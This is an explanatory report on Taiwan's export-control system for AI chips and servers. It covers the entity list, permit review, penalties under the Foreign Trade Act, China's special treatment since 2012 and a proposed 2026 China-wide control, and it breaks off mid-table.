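# Taiwan's Proposed Ban on AI Chip Exports to China Compared with Its Entity List

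## What is an export control, and why do Taiwan's matter for AI?

Taiwan requires exporters to get a government permit before shipping controlled goods to any firm on a register called the entity list. Since June 2025 the list has included Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In June 2026 officials were considering a much wider rule, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. The rule would restrict sales of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to every customer in China and make smuggling them a crime, which can mean prison under Taiwan's trade law. The economy minister confirmed the plan in October, but as of December 2026 the government has given no start date, and the old rules still apply.

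An export control is a law that forbids certain goods from leaving a country until the government approves the sale by issuing an export permit, which American texts mostly call a licence. *Taiwan's Export Control System* (Hanham, Dill and colleagues, 2017) explains that goods move freely in and out by default under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, the statute behind its controls. The main exception for this report is strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), a legal category of goods and technology with possible military use.

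Hanham and colleagues, who interviewed Taiwanese officials for a research centre in California, also describe how export permit applications are reviewed. The exporter applies to the trade agency of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, now the International Trade Administration, and declares what the item is, who will use it and what for. A research institute checks the technical classification, and another agency checks whether the stated use makes sense. To vet the foreign buyer, officials rely largely on Taiwan's own intelligence services, because Taiwan is excluded from most of the international bodies through which governments share such information. At the port, customs computers compare the shipping declaration with the permit. Officials told the researchers that they would generally rather refuse a risky application than have an incident.

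Taiwan issued 12,189 SHTC permits in 2014. Chips have long made up most of its SHTC exports, and in 2015 integrated circuits accounted for 93% of them by value, about $9.2 billion. Every step of the permit procedure is based on what the exporter wrote on the form, so smugglers focus on falsifying it.

### Product, buyer and destination

A government can apply an export control to a product, a buyer or a destination. Under a product control, the maker of a machine tool precise enough to cut missile parts must apply for a permit whichever country the customer is in. Under a buyer control, a laptop dealer can ship to every company in a city except the one on the government's list. A destination control depends mainly on where the product is going, so a supplier can send a pressure gauge to most countries without a permit, but not to North Korea.

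Taiwan has used all of these. It keeps a list of goods that applies only to exports to North Korea and Iran, and that covered 398 tariff codes when Hanham and colleagues wrote. Since 2004 it has also had a "catch-all" rule, under which unlisted goods count as SHTC if officials suspect that the buyer or the intended use is connected to weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, during a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy in South Africa, Taiwan curbed AI chip exports to that country, then reversed the decision two days later.

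Most export controls combine more than one test. Taiwan's entity list combines a product test (is this a controlled item?) with a buyer test (is this customer on the register?). The plan that the minister confirmed in October combines a product test with a destination test. According to *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026), a report in the major Taiwanese daily 自由時報, the plan would add advanced semiconductors and AI servers, the computers that hold the chips, to the control list, and sending them to China in breach of the rules would be an offence under the Foreign Trade Act. The plan would therefore mostly replace the buyer's name with the buyer's country as the test, and state more clearly which hardware is controlled.

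That change matters because the two tests fail in different ways. Suppose a company on the entity list wants a few dozen AI servers. It can have a trading firm registered last month place the order. The exporter checks the list, finds no match, and ships. If investigators later become suspicious, they have to work out who was behind the trading firm and whether the exporter knew. The exporter can often say, perhaps truthfully, that it didn't. Registering a new company is cheap and quick, but a government can list a company only after noticing it, so the list is always somewhat out of date.

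A country-wide rule removes this trick because every shipment to a Chinese address needs a permit, whichever Chinese firm is really buying. Smugglers then have to hide the destination. They usually do this by diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared, often through an intermediary in a third country. Taiwanese authorities suspect that the alleged smugglers they detained in May 2026 had already done this at least once, with a batch of servers that went to Japan and ended up in Hong Kong. On paper that was a sale to Japan, and a rule about China can stop such a sale only if somebody can show where the servers were going to end up.

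Hiding where goods are going is probably more work than hiding the recipient's name. Someone in the third country has to receive the goods, store them, and file a second set of customs papers to re-export them, and each step leaves records. But the practice has a long history in Taiwan. Hanham and colleagues found 25 export-control cases involving Taiwanese people or companies between 2003 and 2016, with goods bound for places such as Iran and North Korea. In many of these cases the network routed the goods through Taiwan, and in some it falsified the end user or the end use.

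Taiwan's government describes the present problem in the same terms. *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes a 6 December 2026 statement in which the economy ministry said it was watching the illegal movement of high-end AI servers to China "via third-party locations". *黃仁勳遭美國國會盯上！AI晶片走私中國惹國安疑慮 台灣擬擴大出口管制* (陳, 2026) reports that the ministry also told exporters to check the other party to a deal, the final use of the goods and where they go afterwards, and that it had held 18 briefings on the rules during the year. This advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the checking to the seller, who earns money only if the sale goes through.

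### From Nvidia's design to a crate at the airport

An AI chip is a processor that can do a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market. One chip is of limited use for a large model, so manufacturers mount several, often eight, in a machine called an AI server, together with memory, networking and cooling. Data centres install these servers by the thousand.

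Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) forms the circuits on silicon wafers. The finished processors are then packaged with stacks of fast memory, much of it from South Korea, and fixed to circuit boards. Server makers, many of the biggest of which are Taiwanese, such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Gigabyte and Pegatron, build the boards into complete machines. Taiwan often exports the chips inside whole servers, so a control that covered only loose chips would miss a good deal of the trade.

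Taiwan manufactures the "vast majority" of the world's supply of these chips, according to the Taipei Times. It also exports large amounts of computer hardware. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, up 44.2% on a year earlier, and that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of the total, or about $192 billion. This category includes ordinary computers, so it somewhat overstates exports of AI servers, but servers have been driving its growth.

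World demand for AI servers is still growing. *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute expects manufacturers to ship 18.6 million servers in 2027, including 5.4 million AI servers. That would be a 17.8% rise in AI server shipments, which implies roughly 4.6 million in 2026. A smuggled batch of a few dozen machines is a tiny share of these shipments, and customs officers can't open every crate.

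An export permit system applies mainly to goods leaving Taiwan's territory, not to everything Taiwanese companies make. A server that a Taiwanese firm assembles in Mexico ships from Mexico and never passes through Taiwanese customs, although the chips inside probably left Taiwan earlier as parts. More server production is moving abroad, but an industry analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) expects the island to keep the more valuable stages, including producing the boards that carry the AI processors and developing new server models. Lee (2026) found in *Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint* that Taiwanese suppliers have also been investing more in China, but mostly in components and much less in assembling complete systems. If both accounts are right, Taiwan's government will still be able to physically stop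 the goods that matter most for at least some years.

Permit requirements can also delay lawful sales. Gigabyte, which does 20 to 25% of its server business in Southeast Asia, has put some server orders for the region on hold while it waits for export permits, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), a Taiwanese business report. Chips and parts for information and communications products make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, according to the same report. A rule on AI chips would affect only the more powerful products in that trade, but the industry understandably wants to know exactly which ones it will cover.

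### Fines and crimes

Breaking an export rule can lead to administrative penalties or criminal prosecution. A government agency can impose administrative penalties without a trial by fining the company, suspending its right to trade, or canceling its registration as an exporter. In a criminal case, a prosecutor has to prove the crime in court, and the sentence can be prison. In 2017, according to Hanham and colleagues, Taiwan's administrative fines for export violations ran from about $890 to $8,900, and the maximum criminal sentence was five years in prison, a fine of about $44,700, or both. The maximum prison term is still five years, and the maximum fine is now around $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

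The obvious difference is deterrence, because a company can build a fine into its prices but can't easily do the same with a manager's five years in prison. But making an offence criminal isn't enough by itself to deter people. One Taiwanese official told Hanham and colleagues that many people in Taiwan saw even the criminal penalties as too low to deter violators, and the researchers added that the authorities often commuted fines.

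I would guess the difference in investigative powers matters at least as much.

A trade agency can ask an exporter to explain an odd invoice. Taiwanese prosecutors who suspect a crime can ask a judge for a warrant to search offices and homes and seize computers. They can also ask the judge to detain a suspect before any charge, for an initial two months, if the suspect might flee or tamper with evidence. These powers are close to essential in diversion cases, because the proof of where a server was really going is usually in private messages and a second set of shipping papers.

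Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung used these powers in the summer of 2026, when they searched the Taiwan office of Super Micro, an American server maker, and several other sites, and questioned people about possible false documents and customs declarations (何, 2026, *台灣偵辦疑涉AI伺服器非法出口案出口管制與供應鏈管理受關注*). The suspected offence concerned paperwork, and without some criminal offence to investigate, the prosecutors would have had no basis for the search.

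Since 2022 the United States has barred sales of advanced AI chips to China without its permission, including sales of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. But Taiwan's courts enforce only Taiwanese law. Taiwanese officials warn would-be sellers that a deal may break US rules. If a seller goes ahead anyway, prosecutors in Taiwan have to find a Taiwanese law that the seller broke in the process. When they made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents.

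## How does Taiwan's entity list work, and what did listing Huawei and SMIC do?

Taiwan's entity list names more than 11,480 companies, organisations and people. Many have nothing to do with chips. The Taliban and al-Qaeda are on it, according to AP's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025).

The International Trade Administration compiles Taiwan's entity list under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. According to its June 2026 release, 中央社's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*, officials from several agencies meet regularly to decide whom to add and remove, working mainly from United Nations Security Council sanctions and allied countries' sanctions and control lists. Entities are therefore usually added to Taiwan's list after they have been listed elsewhere, sometimes years later.

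### What an exporter has to do

The fullest official guide for exporters is a set of training slides, *戰略性高科技貨品(Strategic High-Tech Commodities, SHTC)輸出入規定暨實務* (2018), from 經濟部國際貿易局, the bureau that later became the International Trade Administration. An exporter needs a permit if the product is on the control list, if it entered Taiwan under a government-issued import certificate, if the importer or end user is on the entity list, if the goods could help to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or if anything about the deal looks wrong. The bureau can also order an exporter to apply in a particular case.

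The slides list red flags, such as a small bakery ordering precision computers. Others include a customer who offers cash for an expensive product that buyers normally pay for later, turns down routine installation and maintenance, or wants delivery by a route that makes no sense for the product. Someone selling AI servers could use most of this list unchanged.

The exporter then applies for the permit. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require the application to include the transaction documents and an assurance about the end use from either the foreign government or the foreign buyer. An ordinary permit is valid for six months and can cover several shipments. Exporters can skip the individual permit for some sales to the United States and Japan, such as those worth less than NT$300,000 (roughly US$10,000),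 but only after checking that the buyer is not on the entity list.

Being on the list changes how officials review the application. An official flow chart, 貿易署's *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), allows three working days for a normal case. A listed buyer gets a longer review, as does a buyer on a separate watch list, or one on neither list about whom officials have doubts:

- The government body responsible for that type of product has ten working days to judge whether the declared use fits the goods.
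- Taiwan's overseas missions or other agencies have fifteen working days to look into the buyer and the end use.
- The International Trade Administration collects these opinions, together with any from American units that help with the checks, and decides whether the sale carries a risk of weapons proliferation.
- A disputed case goes to a meeting of several agencies, with ten more working days, and a case that raises a policy question goes to a strategy group, with fifteen.

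A disputed application can therefore take five weeks or more. Officials can still approve exports to a listed company, and neither the chart nor the regulations contain a presumption of refusal. Officials have to judge whether an export raises a weapons concern, which is easier for an Iranian drone maker than for Huawei, which sells phones and network equipment as well as AI chips.

Customs officers make the last check before goods leave, and they will not release a shipment to a listed buyer without a permit. The regulations also require exporters to keep their documents for five years and to hand over what they have if officials ask where the goods eventually went.

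### Any goods, or only controlled ones?

Press reports disagree about which goods need a permit. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) says companies need approval to export "any products" to a listed firm. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), summarising the same official statement, limits the permit requirement to "controlled items". The 自由時報 report *經部新增265實體管制 鎖定伊朗無人機、北韓金流網絡、中港轉運網絡* (林, 2026) also describes the requirement as covering strategic high-tech commodities.

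The agency's own release does not specify any type of goods. It states that firms must get a "strategic high-tech commodities export permit" before exporting to a listed entity, and the permit's name has probably caused the confusion.

The 2018 slides point to the broader reading. Under the procedure they describe, an exporter whose product is not on the control list still needs a permit if the buyer is on the entity list. The slides treat the entity list as part of the catch-all rule, so an ordinary product can become a strategic one because of who is buying it. Both versions in the press would then be roughly right.

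The slides are eight years old, and the ministry amended the regulations in October 2023. Nothing in the amended text narrows the duty, so the broad reading is more likely, though an exporter with an order from Huawei would be wise to ask the ministry.

On this reading, a Taiwanese company needs a permit to send Huawei any server. For a Chinese firm that is not on the entity list, it needs a permit only if that model of server is on the control list or something else about the deal triggers the catch-all rule.

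Subsidiaries are a weak point because the regulations don't extend a parent company's listing to the firms it owns, so a subsidiary generally needs its own entry. The red flags help a little, because one of them is a customer whose name and address resemble those of a firm on a government's list. A subsidiary at its parent's headquarters should raise that flag, but one with an unrelated name in another city might not. The exporter would then notice the link only if it had looked up who owns the customer.

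### What happened before the listing

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. Taiwan did not add the two companies to its own list until June 2025. In between, Taiwanese companies' links with Huawei embarrassed the government at least twice.

In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that the plants belonged to a supply network Huawei was quietly setting up. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other agencies, took up the case, and its investigation report (2025) includes the companies' replies:

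| Company | Work at the Shenzhen plants | Its reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L&K Engineering | Construction for two plants, Pengxinwei and Pensun | Its Chinese subsidiary did only basic interior, electrical and piping work |
| Topco Scientific | Wastewater treatment for Pengxinwei | Its Suzhou unit won the job in early 2022, before the US listed the plant |
| United Integrated Services | Interior work for SwaySure | It never signed a contract with Huawei |
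| Cica-Huntek | Chemical supply systems for Pengxinwei and Pensun | It supplied no chipmaking equipment |

The economy minister of the day promised to investigate and to make sure the companies followed American export controls. (Topco's chairman at the time, Kuo Jyh-huei, himself became economy minister in May 2024.)

An entity listing probably would not have stopped much of this work. Three of the four companies worked through Chinese subsidiaries, and a permit rule covers only what leaves Taiwan. If the plants had been on Taiwan's list, the companies would have needed permits for pipes and pumps shipped from Taiwan, but a Chinese subsidiary could still have hired workers and bought materials in China. An expert whom the Control Yuan consulted made the related complaint that the export rules cover technology only when it is tied to goods, and leave out pure know-how and important data.

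The Control Yuan made the broader criticism that Taiwan bases its list of controlled goods on international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Taiwan is not a member, and members can change the arrangement only by consensus. The report recommended that Taiwan regularly review its own list, as the Netherlands and Japan do, and apply stricter standards to China than to other countries.

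The second embarrassment involved TSMC, Taiwan's most important company, which had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 after the United States extended its Huawei restrictions to foreign chipmakers that use American equipment. In October 2024 it emerged that a Huawei processor contained a chip made by TSMC, and TSMC suspended shipments to a Chinese customer. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, according to AP. *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026) links the diversion of the chip to Huawei with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which Washington adopted in January 2025.

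Taiwan's entity list would probably have missed these chips too, because the order came in under another company's name. TSMC already refused to sell to Huawei, so requiring a permit for such sales would have added little. TSMC also had experience screening customers. The 2018 slides show that it had been running a government-approved internal compliance programme since 2012, and these programmes include checks against the entity list.

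Pressure on Taipei grew in May 2025, when the US government said that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without a licence was breaking American export rules. The same month, Taiwan told the US Bureau of Industry and Security that it planned to strengthen its controls on sensitive semiconductors and chip technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List*. Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC a few weeks later. The timing suggests a connection, but the official announcement mentioned neither event.

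### The update of 10 June 2025

The International Trade Administration published the new list on 10 June, but it drew little notice until Bloomberg reported it on 15 June. The ministry confirmed it the same day, so some accounts date the update to the 15th. The update added 601 names from countries including Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

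The ministry cited national security and the prevention of weapons proliferation for all 601 names and gave no separate explanation for Huawei or SMIC. Bloomberg described the purpose more specifically, as limiting the two companies' ability to develop advanced AI chips. That fits AP's description of them as the makers of China's most advanced homegrown AI chips, which they hope will replace Nvidia's. Beijing called the matter an internal affair.

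The immediate effect on trade seems to have been small. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) cites the Taiwanese business newspaper Economic Daily News, which found little reaction among local technology companies. Most declined to comment, noting they had already distanced themselves from Huawei or stopped shipping to it after the US blacklisted it. The newspaper also saw a possible benefit, since many of Huawei's rivals in phones and networking are Taiwanese.

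This evidence is thin because it relies on what companies told a reporter, and a supplier still selling to Huawei had good reason to keep quiet. But it fits the history, since American rules already covered the most valuable items and the biggest supplier had stopped selling to Huawei almost five years earlier. Any remaining trade was probably in ordinary parts and materials, and there is no public count of the permits that companies requested or officials refused for them.

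Before Taiwan listed Huawei in June 2025, a Taiwanese company selling it an ordinary component generally had to comply only with American export law, and only if the component involved American technology. The company now also needs a permit from Taiwan's government, and Taiwanese customs can hold the shipment without help from Washington. Penalties are still light, and for most goods sent to China without a permit they are administrative.

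The listing had less effect on the trade in AI servers. Huawei and SMIC make chips, so they need manufacturing, materials and equipment most from Taiwan. The list affects a Chinese cloud company that wants Nvidia servers only if that company is itself listed.

### Updates since then

The agency has revised the list every few months.

| Published | Names added | Names removed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
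| 10 June 2025 | 601 | – | 10,844 |
| 16 September 2025 | 279 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 213 | – | – |
| 1 April 2026 | 65 | 8 | – |
| 9 June 2026 | 265 | 13 | more than 11,480 |

The September figure comes from Taiwan News, the December one from 中央社, and the April ones from Global Trade Alert's *Strategic High-Tech Commodities (SHTC) Export Entity Management List updated (April 2026)* (2026). Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade restrictions around the world, may have undercounted in April, since its entry for June 2026 has 145 additions and six removals, compared with the official 265 and 13.

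Applying every change in the table to the starting figure of 10,844 gives 11,645, about 165 more than the official figure, presumably because the agency also removed or merged other entries. The eight removals in April were a tiny share of the list, and the next update added 265 names, so the removals did not start a trend towards loosening it.

That update appeared on 9 June 2026, the same day the press first reported the plan for a wider control on AI chips. It added names from Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates, among other places. 林 highlights several Iranian drone and aerospace suppliers, a North Korean computer company and a North Korean bank, all of which the United States had already sanctioned. The update also added Chinese and Hong Kong traders and shipping companies that officials believe help others evade sanctions, such as an import-export firm in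 Yiwu, a Chinese city known for its wholesale markets.

Adding middlemen to the entity list is sensible, because smugglers of any kind need someone to order the goods and someone to forward them. A trading company that has done this for Iran could do it for a data centre. But the middlemen 林 describes came to officials' attention over sanctions evasion, and the article mentions no case involving AI servers.

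### The older American listings

Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank argued that officials could now close a gap in the list, which omits some entities that the United States listed before 2022. The researcher wants Taiwan to review those earlier U.S. listings and decide which entities to add, without automatically adopting every American designation.

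Huawei and SMIC had both been on the American list for more than four years before Taiwan added them. If officials left out the two best-known names in Chinese technology for that long, they have probably left out less famous ones too. An unlisted firm's purchase of controlled goods gets the three-day review unless something else arouses suspicion, and the firm may need no permit for other goods.

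Copying the whole American list would be fast, and Taiwanese officials wouldn't have to justify each name to Beijing or to exporters about to lose a customer. But Washington has listed some Chinese companies over human rights abuses, while Taiwan reviews permits for the risk of weapons proliferation. If Taiwan added those companies, its reviewers would have to apply a test that has little to do with why the companies were listed. Reviewing names one at a time avoids this problem, but it takes staff, and companies can keep buying until they are listed.

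The ministry does not appear to have replied to the researcher publicly, and its announced plans are different. In November, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry intends to align Taiwan's rules with the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology. As of December 2026 that is still a plan, and how closely Taiwanese officials examine a sale still depends largely on whether the Chinese buyer is on the entity list.

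## Why was sending AI chips to China not a crime in Taiwan?

Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, people can go to prison for sending controlled goods without a permit to a restricted area, which is a place on a short official list. China is on that list only for twelve types of chipmaking machine. Someone who ships any other controlled product to China without a permit risks a fine or a trading ban, and a product that isn't controlled usually needs no permit. These rules applied when the press reported the plan for a wider control in June 2026, and they still apply in December.

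### The duty to get a permit, and the penalties

Taiwan's legislature last changed the penalties in December 2019, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs publishes the current English text as the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019). Article 13 bans the export of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) without authorisation and requires exporters to declare the end use and end user truthfully. With a few exemptions, the permit requirement applies whatever the destination, so a company needs a permit to ship a controlled machine tool to Germany as well as to Iran.

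The destination matters mainly for the punishment. Article 27 makes three acts a crime:

- sending SHTC to a restricted area without authorisation
- redirecting goods to a restricted area before they reach Taiwan, after Taiwan has issued an import certificate for them
- changing the declared use or user of imported goods without authorisation, so that they go towards making nuclear, biochemical or missile weapons

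The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine of NT$3 million (around $92,500), or both. If an employee commits the crime at work, the employer is liable for the same fine. Under Article 27-1, the trade agency must also suspend the exporter from trading for one month to one year, or cancel its registration.

Article 27-2 covers the corresponding acts where no restricted area or weapons programme is involved. The trade agency may fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its trading for up to a year or cancel its registration. (The English translation has a confusing slip, which makes switching imported goods to weapons production an administrative violation as well as a crime. In the Chinese text, in the presidential gazette of 25 December 2019, the administrative article covers only changes of use that do *not* involve weapons.)

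The earlier version of the law, the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2013), set administrative fines of NT$30,000 to NT$300,000 and a maximum criminal fine of NT$1.5 million. In 2019 the legislature doubled the criminal maximum and raised the administrative one tenfold, so a company now risks a fine of up to NT$3 million whichever article applies. That is probably less than the price of one high-end AI server. The criminal article also allows prison sentences for individuals and lets prosecutors ask for searches and detention.

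A trading ban also has limits. Under Article 31, a suspended exporter can still complete deals it made before the suspension, once the agency has verified them. A company that loses its registration can't register again for two years, but the article does not appear to stop its owners from registering a different company.

Prosecutors do use the Act against computer companies. The defendant in the Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 112年度上訴字第702號* was GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte. The case concerned the December 2018 conduct of a sales manager who could approve orders of up to 100 units and arrange their shipment. The court held that the company had a duty to set up export-compliance procedures, train its staff and audit its exports, and it dismissed appeals by both the prosecutors and the company. The goods had presumably gone to a restricted area other than China, since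 finished computers are not among the twelve types of machine. If the manager had sent the same goods to an ordinary company in Shanghai, the trade agency could have fined GIGAIPC, but prosecutors would have had no case under Article 27.

### China and the twelve machines

Under Article 13, the economy ministry announces which goods are SHTC and which areas are restricted. It can therefore turn an administrative violation into a crime, or the reverse, by publishing a notice, without any change to the Act.

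In 2012 it decided to relax the penalties for China. At the time the restricted areas were Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria and China, as Shih (2012), in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*, reported. An employee who sent any SHTC to China without a permit could get five years. The ministry's draft, due to take effect at the end of May 2012, made China a non-restricted area for everything except these machines for processing semiconductor wafers:

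- lithography equipment, photoresist coaters, photoresist developers and photoresist strippers
- etching machines, deposition equipment, ion implanters and rapid thermal processors
- chemical mechanical polishers, cleaning equipment, dryers and electron microscopes

Chang Chun-fu, then deputy head of the trade bureau, told Shih that local firms had long asked for the change. He also argued that major countries treated China differently from Iran and North Korea, and that stricter rules would put Taiwanese firms at an unfair disadvantage. Another official, Jeremy Shen, denied that the government was loosening its controls, saying that the list of goods stayed the same and exporters still needed permits.

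Shen was right about the permits, but the change greatly altered the penalties for exporting without one. Chang's comparison with other countries was weaker on penalties than on permits, because wilfully breaking American export rules is a crime whichever country the goods go to.

The ministry adopted the draft's treatment of China. The April 2022 text of its official notice on SHTC, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區*, lists the same twelve types of machine and applies the rules for non-restricted areas to all other SHTC bound for China. (Cuba has since been removed from the list of restricted areas.) The accounting firm EY's January 2026 guide for exporters, *出口管制政策與企業因應策略*, describes China's status in the same way.

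China's status does not appear to have changed since. The Ministry of Economic Affairs revised its lists of controlled goods in February 2026, and on 5 November it amended the same notice again, changing only the lists for North Korea and Iran. The economy minister plans to make AI chip smuggling a crime, but no new rule has followed yet.

The twelve exceptions made some sense when the main worry was that China would learn to make advanced chips, but they don't stop a Chinese company from buying finished ones. Under this Act, a dealer can go to prison for shipping a controlled wafer dryer to Shanghai without a permit, but not for shipping Nvidia servers there.

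The notice also applies only to the "mainland area", and Taiwanese law generally treats Hong Kong and Macau separately from the mainland. The criminal article may therefore not cover even the twelve machines if their declared destination is Hong Kong.

### Were AI chips and servers on the control list?

The two main SHTC lists cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and ordinary military goods. Further lists cover exports to North Korea, Iran, and Russia and Belarus. If a product is on none of the lists that apply to its destination, it falls under the ordinary export rules. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing Export of Commodities* (2023), a registered company needs no export permit for goods not on the restricted list.

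The United States introduced its controls on AI chips unilaterally in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They did not come from the Wassenaar Arrangement or the other international agreements on which Taiwan bases its dual-use list, so a government that copied only the international lists would have missed them.

For example, the ministry proposed its most recent large revision on 17 November 2025, adding 18 items in three categories: advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. An official told the Taipei Times that the ministry revises its lists every year and had consulted the international agreements to keep Taiwan's categories in line with them. Companies had 60 days to comment. The revision took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Update of dual-use goods and technology list and general military goods list*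 (2025).

The new semiconductor items included "complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor chips", which almost certainly meant chips that work at the extreme cold many quantum computers need. The neighbouring items were low-temperature cooling systems and low-temperature wafer-probing equipment. The entry could be misread as covering AI chips, because nearly every modern processor, including Nvidia's, is a complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor chip. But if it had covered ordinary processors, most of Taiwan's chip exports would have immediately needed permits, and the change would have been noticed.

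The government's own statements also suggest that Taiwan had no control aimed at AI hardware. When prosecutors asked a court to detain three alleged smugglers on 21 May 2026, the trade agency warned Taiwanese exporters to obey the American controls on AI servers but described Taiwan's own rules only in general terms. 中央社, Taiwan's national news agency, carried the warning in *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*. The minister's October plan to add such hardware to the control list, reported by Tom's Hardware, would also make little sense if the list already covered it.

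In June 2026, Taiwan's list probably had no entry written for AI chips or servers, though some AI servers may still have needed a permit under older entries. The Wassenaar list has long included very fast computers, but it measures their speed in high-precision arithmetic, the kind used in scientific simulations, while AI mostly runs on low-precision arithmetic. Some AI servers are probably also fast enough at high-precision arithmetic to be covered. This would be consistent with Gigabyte's wait for export permits on some server orders in 2026.

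This uncertainty doesn't affect criminal liability. Even a server clearly on the dual-use list was not one of the twelve wafer-making machines, so sending it to China without a permit was at most an administrative violation.

Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' rules on strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), a company that wants to re-export imported SHTC must include the original exporting country's approval in its permit application, if that country requires one. Taiwanese officials would therefore ask to see the American licence for a controlled server imported from the United States, but the permit system doesn't require them to ask if the server isn't controlled.

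### Goods that become controlled because of the deal

Taiwan's catch-all rule can also apply to unlisted products. The 2022 notice gives the warning signs that trigger it, and the first is that the buyer is on Taiwan's entity list. This supports the broader reading of that list, under which a company needs a permit to sell Huawei even an ordinary product.

Several of the other signs would fit a typical server-smuggling deal, including a buyer with almost no business history, a freight forwarder as the final consignee, a last-minute change of recipient and an unusual shipping route. On a literal reading, a Taiwanese exporter who saw any of these in an order for AI servers already needed a permit, even if the servers were on no list and the buyer was in Japan.

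In practice this rule is hard to use against smugglers. The trade agency usually learns about the warning signs after the goods have gone, and an exporter can dispute whether a customer's behaviour was abnormal. Even if the agency wins the dispute, the penalty for a shipment to China or Japan is still administrative.

### Slow lists and scattered laws

The Control Yuan had criticised Taiwan's reliance on international agreements in a March 2025 report, before the June 2026 proposal. It found that the agreements were decades old and had failed to keep up with technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members, for example, hold only one full meeting a year.

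In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Taiwan introduced its own separate list of controlled high-tech goods for Russia and Belarus, and it later updated the list to match American and European controls, according to Global Sanctions, a reference site on sanctions law. The Foreign Trade Act therefore did not force the ministry to wait for an international agreement before controlling AI chips, but the government had not chosen to restrict them for China, a much bigger customer than Russia or Belarus.

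The Russian list also shows that a country-specific list doesn't create a crime by itself. The ministry never made Russia a restricted area, and a company that breaks the Russian controls for the first time faces a fine of NT$1 million.

The Control Yuan's other complaint was that Taiwan's rules on sensitive technology are spread over too many laws and orders. It sorted them into six groups:

- the National Security Act's rules on trade secrets in "national core key technologies"
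- ordinary trade-secret law
- laws on state secrets and cybersecurity
- export controls under the Foreign Trade Act
- reviews of investment to and from China
- rules on research that the government has paid for

Selling finished AI chips to China without a permit was at worst punishable by a fine, while stealing chip secrets can lead to a long prison sentence. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer from the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data, according to the Taipei Times. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign power can also count as economic espionage if the technology is on the government's list of core technologies. In October 2024 the government proposed adding the design of high-performance AI chips to that list. Theft and sales do different kinds of harm, since a buyer of chips doesn't learn how to make them, but a Chinese company that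 wants to train a large AI model next year needs the chips more than the designs.

An expert whom the Control Yuan consulted wanted a separate export-control law and a special law for AI and other new technologies, modelled on the American system. The expert said this would be difficult because the government had twice tried to pass a law protecting sensitive technology, and both attempts failed after companies objected that the drafts were too broad. In its own conclusions, the Control Yuan instead asked ministries to review the existing laws regularly and to strengthen investigation and enforcement.

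In April 2026, after the ministries replied, a Control Yuan committee closed what appears to be the same case. Its summary of their replies describes mostly practical improvements. The economy ministry had a research institute build a database to help customs officers recognise controlled goods, and the database went into use in February 2024. The ministry had also helped 85 companies set up internal export-control systems. These measures help officials enforce the list, but the database can't flag a server that isn't on it. The summary mentions no plan to control AI chips or to change China's status.

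### What prosecutors could charge

The table shows how the Foreign Trade Act treated different shipments in June 2026, assuming the sender had no permit and told the truth on the customs forms.

| Shipment | Status | Maximum penalty under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
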